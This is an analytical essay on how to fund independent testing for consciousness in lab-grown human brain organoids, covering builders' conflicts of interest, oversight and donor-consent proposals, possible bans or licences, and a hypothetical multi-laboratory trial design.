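Researchers are aware that ethical controversy could threaten their funding. Stanford law professor Hank Greely told Undark he was heartened that scientists were taking the ethics seriously, whether because a bad outcome would be wrong or because the headlines would "hurt their funding". Fear of bad publicity can make a laboratory more careful, but it can also discourage researchers from testing for experience because they might find it.

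None of this shows that any funder has rejected a good proposal for fear of the result, and there may have been few proposals to reject. A funder could reasonably spend its money elsewhere because most scientists think present organoids are extremely unlikely to be conscious, and no one has a test ready to validate on them. The incentives matter more as the tissue becomes more complex, because the people best placed to notice that consciousness is no longer so unlikely will also have the most to lose by saying so.

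### When the builders run the tests

At both Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins, the team trying to make organoids more capable will also decide what counts as a sign of consciousness. A team has to choose a theory, a measure and a cut-off, and several choices may be defensible. If it wants to continue its experiments, it can choose a test that today's organoids could not pass, such as one that requires a brain-wide workspace, and its members may sincerely believe that this is the best test.

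In a 2017 review of research on drugs and medical devices, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. A sponsor's preferences have more room to influence a test for experience in cells in a dish, because researchers haven't agreed on what outcome to measure, as they had in the medical trials, where one outcome was whether patients lived longer.

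Financial interests can also bias research toward finding sentience. Claiming that neurons in a dish are sentient attracts attention, as the DishBrain team discovered, and that can bring in money. A company that wants to reassure regulators benefits from a test that rarely detects sentience, but a test with too many false positives helps a laboratory that wants to impress donors.

The Braingeneers, a research group based at Santa Cruz, have received tens of millions of dollars in public and charitable money over a decade, according to UC Santa Cruz's *The frontier of brain science* (2026). The group now wants partners for a platform that would run thousands of organoid experiments at once. In May 2026 it presented its work to scientists and potential partners in Menlo Park, California. The guests included a director from the John Templeton Foundation.

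The audience watched an organoid learning to balance a virtual pole on a cart. A volunteer then tried the same game with a keyboard and struggled. Ash Robbins, who ran the demonstration, concluded, "There is no way the organoids are doing it by accident." But a few lines of software can balance a pole that a person with a keyboard would drop, so the volunteer's difficulty is little evidence of what the neurons had learned.

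The organisers asked Greely to open a discussion of what ethical guardrails the technology should have, and the guests broadly agreed on developing them alongside the science. The meeting's rules kept the speakers anonymous, which probably made them more candid but also means that outsiders cannot know which funders asked for safeguards, or whether any offered to pay for them.

Builders have a strong argument that only they can run the tests, because they know how old each culture is, what chemicals it has received and which electrodes have failed. Without this information, an outsider could mistake a loose connection for a sign of experience. Builders will also be the first to see an organoid do something unexpected. At Johns Hopkins, Lena Smirnova has begun work on rules like those for animal research, including possible limits on an organoid's age, before any organoid has shown a hint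 of consciousness. Starting this early lets her influence the experiments, which an ethicist who arrived after they ended could not do.

This is a good argument for involving builders, but not for letting them choose the cut-off or decide whether to publish. People without a stake in the company could do both if they had the data. The claim that only builders have the systems is also less true than it used to be. An outside laboratory could rent a CL1 for a year for about $26,400, or four of FinalSpark's organoids for $13,000 including the set-up fee. The Santa Cruz team has promised to make all its software and hardware designs open source.

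Customers who rent access must use the cells and chip that Cortical Labs chooses, and the company can decline a customer. Renters see only their own experiments, while the company can look at the activity of every unit it runs. If an unusual pattern appeared in one culture out of a hundred, the company could find it easily, but a customer with a single machine would be almost certain to miss it.

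Researchers who are independent of the builders can still have conflicts of interest. Melloni and Dehaene do not sell biological computers, but Dehaene has spent decades developing the theory behind their eight tests. Koch, who supports IIT, has received money to study the index that IIT inspired. Cogitate addressed this problem by having neutral researchers handle the data. No comparable arrangement appears to exist for tests on organoids, and the people who run those tests may have a commercial as well as a theoretical interest in the result.

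## Which research to fund first

Researchers and ethicists have suggested six starting points for funding independent research on experience in neural tissue. A funder could try to settle the theory of consciousness, test the systems that exist today, check whether the tests work on people and animals, watch the tissue for warning signs, build up oversight and consult the public, or support a halt on some kinds of system.

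The order of funding matters because some projects depend on others. For example, a team might spend years validating a test on neurons grown from one donor's cells, then discover that the donor never agreed to their use in a computer.

### Settling the theory first

McKeown argues that researchers can only guess about suffering until they understand consciousness. This implies that all testing should wait until researchers agree on a theory, although nobody prominent in the debate appears to have asked for that. If he is right, money spent on early tests could be wasted. For example, a laboratory that paid for the local-global test would learn little about experience if a local theory proved true.

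Waiting for one theory of consciousness to win could take decades. The Cogitate project began testing two theories in 2019 and published its main results in 2025, but supporters of both kept their views. By then, laboratories had gone from single organoids to a pain pathway with four connected parts. A funder who waited might have nothing to offer when a regulator needed an answer.

### Testing today's systems, or checking the tests first

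Melloni and Dehaene want tests for organoids ready before a conscious organoid becomes likely. Their argument also supports having several laboratories run one shared set of tests on the systems now on sale, though as far as is known they have not asked for this. Testing today's tissue could provide a baseline. Without one, a laboratory that first tested organoids in 2035 and got high scores could not tell whether organoids had changed or had always scored that way.

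Some scientists also want tests to ease public concern. Prabhune (2025), in *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*, describes a panel whose members all agreed that organoids are not conscious but discussed simple tests that laboratories could repeat for this purpose. A test meant to reassure people needs high sensitivity, which nobody has measured in a dish. The panel also relied on definitions of consciousness that involve forming and keeping memories, so a test based on them would measure learning rather than experience.

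Lavazza's plan for adapting the perturbational complexity index (PCI) starts with calibration, and Bayne and colleagues favour a similar sequence, because people can tell researchers when a test is wrong. An uncalibrated score can also do harm, because a claim that a dish is or is not conscious is hard to withdraw once a company or newspaper has repeated it.

Testing organoids now conflicts less than it seems to with calibrating the test first. A laboratory can record how organoids respond to pulses this year, but it has to wait to interpret the recordings until someone has checked the test on people. If the laboratory keeps the raw data, others can rescore it later with a better test.

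### Watching for warning signs

In November 2025, seventy scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering fifty years earlier. Sergiu Pașca and Hank Greely convened the meeting. The Dana Foundation (2026), which helped to pay for it, released the report in September 2026. According to the 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, an international system for guiding the field should do five things:

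1. follow publications, conferences and funding to spot new capabilities early
2. bring scientists, ethicists, patients, funders and journalists together regularly
3. write practical guidance on ethics review, consent, animal welfare and communication
4. advise and train the local committees that review experiments
5. study public attitudes and discuss the research with the public

Participants agreed that monitoring was urgent, but did not settle whether a new organisation or an existing one should do it, or who would pay. One working group pointed out that nobody knows how much neural organoid research is going on, because there is no central record.

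Participants suggested watching for experience by comparing organoids with simple animals that show evidence of sentience, and by tracking sustained rhythms, responses to stimuli and signs that the tissue represents its own internal state. Some combinations of size, complexity and function would then trigger compulsory ethics review. The stem cell society's guidelines currently ask laboratories only to report work on organoids in a dish, however complex the tissue is.

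Monitoring of this kind is not presented as a way to detect experience, so people with opposing theories can support it. It also resembles a review that influenced Britain's decision to give crabs, lobsters and octopuses legal protection. Researchers assessed the evidence for sentience in these animals using eight criteria, some about nervous systems and some about behaviour. The precedent is imperfect because cells in a dish show little or no behaviour to assess.

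A warning sign is useful only if it is uncommon and clearly defined. Organoids already produce sustained rhythms and respond to stimulation, so either sign alone would send many ordinary experiments to review. "Representing an internal state" is too vague, because two committees could disagree about whether the same recording showed it. Yes-or-no questions that a laboratory can answer would work better, such as whether the tissue includes a brainstem region or alternates between sleep-like and wake-like activity.

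In *Human brain organoid code of conduct*, Hoppe, Habib and colleagues (2023) propose a graded scale. They would place organoids with a loose mixture of cell types near the bottom, those that resemble one brain region above them, and connected regions higher still. Studies near the top would get more oversight. This would help a committee with limited time decide where to look first. But the scale ranks tissue by its structure, so someone who thinks a small local circuit can have experiences has no reason to consider the lowest-ranked tissue safe.

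The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, favours a similar system. Its 2026 report, *Neural Organoids*, is separate from the journal article on sentience with the same main title discussed earlier. The Council wants British tissue banks, regulators, journal editors and research funders to write guidance together, including a list of signs that a model may be developing sentience. Finding one of these signs would prompt closer ethical scrutiny but would not stop the research. The Council has since agreed to lead the group, according to its *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*.

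The Council suggests looking at how complex the tissue is, how researchers study it and what they hope to achieve. One of its examples is connecting tissue to a computer system that lets the tissue interact with an environment, which every closed-loop biological computer does. Another is research that aims to reproduce pain responses, which the Stanford assembloid does in part. A committee can check for both before an experiment begins, while the design is still easy to change.

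Monitoring also requires records, and the Nuffield report recommends that British universities and companies log every project that uses neural organoids. The Council sees a strong case for a national register too, but no organisation is an obvious choice to run one and nobody could force laboratories to contribute. A voluntary register would probably be least complete for private companies, which often lack the ethics committees universities have.

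### Consulting the public and the donors

The Nuffield report asks Britain's main research funders to give priority to studies of public attitudes, since nobody had yet carried out such a study in Britain. A good reason to do this early is that no test can determine how large a risk of suffering a regulator should accept, and the answer affects how good a test has to be. In the earlier example, a positive result from the 95% test raised the chance that a culture was conscious from 0.1% to 1.9%. A laboratory would then have to take precautions if people wanted them whenever the chance exceeded 1%, but not if they wanted them only above 5%. With the 5% threshold, the funder would need a better test or a second one.

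Public engagement can easily become public relations. At Asilomar, scientists and patient advocates often stressed the need for speed, while bioethicists were more likely to stress guardrails, according to KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026). Both groups agreed on keeping the public informed, but that is different from asking people what they think. John Evans, a sociologist who has surveyed Americans about organoids, told Prabhune that researchers should find out what worries people without prompting them. He found that many think the tissue stays connected to the person who donated the cells, a worry that a laboratory could address without learning whether the tissue feels anything.

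In July 2026, researchers warned in *Nature* that people who give cells for medical research often do not know that their tissue could end up in a computer. Many donors sign a "broad consent", which allows future studies not yet planned. Exame's *Células cerebrais humanas podem virar computadores* (2026) reports that the forms rarely mention computing or engineering, and that the researchers consider this a more immediate problem than consciousness. The researchers cite the Havasupai, a Native American people whose members gave blood for diabetes research in the 1990s. Years later, they learned that scientists had also used it to study mental illness and ancestry, and the dispute went to court.

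Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate* reports that the researchers would prefer laboratories to make new cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to biocomputing. If that is impossible, they say, laboratories should ask the original donors for consent again. An independent committee should decide only if neither option is feasible, for example because nobody can identify the donor.

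Doing some of this work early could save laboratories from having to recheck their tests later, though it would not bring anyone closer to detecting experience. Tests need standard tissue, which comes from a small number of cell lines. If a donor objected and a laboratory had to replace a line, it would have to check its tests again on the new one. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, thinks that signing a consent form once cannot cover tissue that may live for 1,000 days or longer. She told Prabhune that the field needs "mechanisms of continual governance", and suggested advisory panels that include patients' families.

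Funding oversight first may not lead to a test of experience. The Asilomar report calls for draft guidelines within two to three years, covering transplants into animals, donor consent, misuse, communication and medical treatments. It leaves sentience in a dish to monitoring and a separate academic discussion instead, and the guidelines would not normally be delayed for either. Caroline Montojo, the Dana Foundation's president, has similar priorities. In *From Principles to Practice* (Montojo, 2026), she singles out questions about the welfare of animals that receive human tissue, what donors should know and when a review committee needs outside expertise.

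This separation is reasonable, since the guidelines would otherwise be delayed until there was a theory, which may never happen. But it also means an organisation could meet every oversight target without funding any experiments on experience.

### Stopping some kinds of work

Birch offers the most developed case for restrictions. He holds that it is reckless or negligent to risk causing a sentience candidate to suffer without considering what precautions would be proportionate. He proposes two responses and does not choose between them.

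One option is a ban, either for a fixed time or indefinitely, on making the type of organoid that has become a candidate. Birch compares this with the British law against research on human embryos older than 14 days. Scientists could learn a great deal from older embryos, but society accepts the loss because there is other valuable work to do. Similarly, a laboratory could study simpler neural organoids, or kidney or gut organoids.

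The other response is to allow the research but require a licence, as Britain does for experiments on animals. Scientists would have to show that they needed a sentience candidate and that tissue without brainstem structures would not work. An ethics board would then weigh the possible suffering against the benefits.

Birch's strongest argument for licensing is consistency. Suppose a scientist could answer a question using either mice, which almost certainly suffer, or organoids, which only might suffer. A rule that banned the organoids and allowed the mice could increase suffering. He therefore opposes a general ban on organoid research and suggests that governments should also consider banning some animal experiments that organoids could replace.

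A halt that lasts until a test exists goes further than Birch does, though a reader could infer it from his concern about risk. It would give companies a reason to pay for tests, because they could not sell certain machines without a test. But nobody knows whether a convincing test is possible, so the halt might never end. Participants at Asilomar cautioned against bans based on speculation but accepted that restrictions might become necessary later. The Nuffield Council considers new legislation premature because current models lack the complexity that might indicate sentience.

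A ban could also stop experiments that would improve the tests. Researchers who want to compare sleep-like and wake-like states in organoids may need to add something that controls arousal. That could make the tissue a sentience candidate under Birch's brainstem rule, so a ban could apply to the tissue they most want to study. A licence would let them make a small amount of it under supervision.

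Birch's proposed rule depends on anatomy and sleep-wake cycles, so applying it requires no test for consciousness. A funder could therefore pay for a modest study of brainstem organoids, which Annie Kathuria's laboratory already grows. Those that Undark saw were about a month old and a millimetre wide, so they were probably far too simple to regulate arousal. But researchers could record from older ones, and from assembloids that include them, for several days at a time to see whether they alternate between two stable states. If they did, a regulator would immediately have a reason to consider precautions.

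### Comparing the programmes

A programme is easier to judge if its supporters state in advance what would count as failure. The milestones and failure criteria below are suggestions, and the costs come from existing grants for similar work.

| Programme | Question it answers | First milestone | What would count as failure | Decision it would change | Comparable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory first | Which theories of consciousness survive? | A result that separates local theories from global ones | Both sides explain the result away | Which features of a dish to worry about | About $5m (Cogitate) |
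| Shared tests now | Do the tests give stable results in living tissue? | Several laboratories get similar scores from the same systems | Scores depend more on the laboratory than on the tissue | Which tests to keep | About $2m (one NSF team) |
| Calibration first | Do scores match what people report, and does the same rule work in animals? | Higher scores before a reported dream than before a dreamless awakening | No difference, or a new cut-off for every group | Whether a score from a dish counts as evidence | $230,000 (recordings from sleepers) to $3.5m (monkeys and mice) |
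| Warning signs | Is the tissue acquiring features that matter under credible theories? | An agreed list, with laboratories reporting against it | Tissue passes an agreed limit and nobody notices | Which projects get extra review | No comparable grant found |
| Oversight and consultation | What risks will people accept, and what have donors agreed to? | A public study of acceptable limits, and new consent forms | Laboratories ignore the guidance | Which cells laboratories may use, and for what | Part of each $2m NSF award |
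| Halt or licence | Which tissue should laboratories not make freely? | A definition that an inspector can apply | The rule catches harmless tissue or misses the tissue it was meant for | Whether an experiment may go ahead | No comparable grant found; the main cost is lost research |

These figures are rough guides. The $230,000 grant, for example, paid for research on how people lose consciousness in sleep, not for validating a test. But none of the programmes looks expensive next to the $87 million that NIH has committed to standard organoid methods. A single funder could afford to start several at once, so it would mainly have to decide which programmes should wait for results from others.

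Keeping records, asking donors and recording from today's tissue can start now. But a laboratory would need calibration before telling the public what a score meant, and a regulator would need it even more before basing a ban on a score.

### A trial in several laboratories

Suppose five laboratories each test 32 systems, with eight of each of the following kinds:

- organoids
- organoids under the anaesthetic propofol
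- flat cultures of neurons
- networks of neurons simulated on a computer

That makes 160 systems. Each laboratory runs the same pulse test and the same sequence test, with settings and scoring rules fixed in advance. As in Cogitate, researchers with no stake in the outcome handle the data.

The experimenters can see whether tissue is flat or round, so they cannot be blind to what they are testing. A separate team should score the recordings, which would be labeled only with a number. The simulated networks would have to produce files in the same format as a real chip, with the same number of channels and similar electrical noise. A technician would treat the organoids from coded bottles containing either propofol or the same liquid without the drug.

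If two laboratories got different scores, the cause could be the tissue or the test. They could find out which in stages. First, they could score the same set of recordings, so that any disagreement came from the scoring. They could then test identical copies of one simulated network, which would expose differences in how they had set up the test. Finally, they could take turns testing the same rented organoid over the internet, although it might change between sessions.

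The trial would show how reliable each test is. A simple measure compares the real differences between cultures with all the differences in the scores:

reliability = *C* / (*C* + *L* + *R*)

*C* is how much scores vary because the cultures really differ, *L* is how much they vary between laboratories, and *R* is how much they vary when one laboratory repeats the test on one culture. All three are variances, a statistical measure of spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *C* is 0.0040, *L* is 0.0010 and *R* is 0.0015. The reliability, *C*/(*C* + *L* + *R*), is then 0.0040/0.0065, or about 62%. If the laboratories agreed on stricter settings, *L* might fall to 0.0002, and averaging three repeats would cut *R* to 0.0005, which together would raise the reliability to about 85%.

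With the first set of numbers, two laboratories that tested the same unchanged culture would get scores more than 0.1 apart about one time in six, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. Anyone watching for warning signs could easily mistake that gap for a change in the tissue. With the improved numbers, a gap that large would occur less than one time in a hundred.

The trial would also show whether the tests can tell the four kinds of system apart. The scoring team would identify about 40 of the 160 correctly by guessing. If it identified 112, or 70%, luck could not plausibly explain the result. But the scores might differ only because the electrodes reach more of a flat culture than of an organoid.

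Two harder comparisons would help. The laboratories could tune some of the simulated networks to match an organoid's average firing rate and the timing of its bursts. If a test could not distinguish these networks from the real organoid, it might be measuring little more than those two properties. The laboratories could also quieten some organoids with a drug that is not an anaesthetic, as a control for propofol.

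Now suppose that everything goes well and the pulse test gives these average scores in every laboratory:

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Organoids | 0.20 |
| Organoids under propofol | 0.12 |
| Flat cultures | 0.14 |
| Simulated networks | 0.20 |

People with different views of consciousness could accept every number in the table and still disagree about which of the four systems have experience. A supporter of integrated information theory (IIT) could say that the organoids have more experience than the flat cultures, and that the simulated networks have almost none despite their high score. A supporter of global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) could say that none of the four is conscious because none has a workspace. Someone who thinks experience requires a body would also say that none of them feels anything.

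The trial cannot settle their disagreement because the organisers know which systems are organoids but not which, if any, have experiences. If these scores are equally likely whether or not organoids feel something, someone who began with a 0.1% estimate that they do should keep that estimate afterwards. Even if the scoring team identified all 160 systems correctly, the test would have been 100% accurate only at recognising organoids, and its sensitivity and specificity for experience would still be unknown.

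The trial could still rule tests out. A test that gives different results in different laboratories is too unreliable to use. If a test's score does not fall when propofol disrupts mature tissue, the test is probably missing something that matters in people. Tests that passed both checks would be worth the cost of calibrating on sleeping people and patients.

Access to the living systems would be a small part of the budget. At current prices, renting one CL1 and four of FinalSpark's organoids for a year costs about $39,400, or $197,000 for five laboratories. A grant the size of one NSF award would be about ten times that total, leaving most of the money for staff, simulations and analysis. The suppliers would have to allow the drugs to be used, and the laboratories would probably need to grow some tissue themselves to get enough organoids of the same age.

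If none of the tests gave consistent results, the funder would have good reason to stop paying for test scores and instead fund records of age, anatomy and sleep-wake cycles until someone designed a better test.
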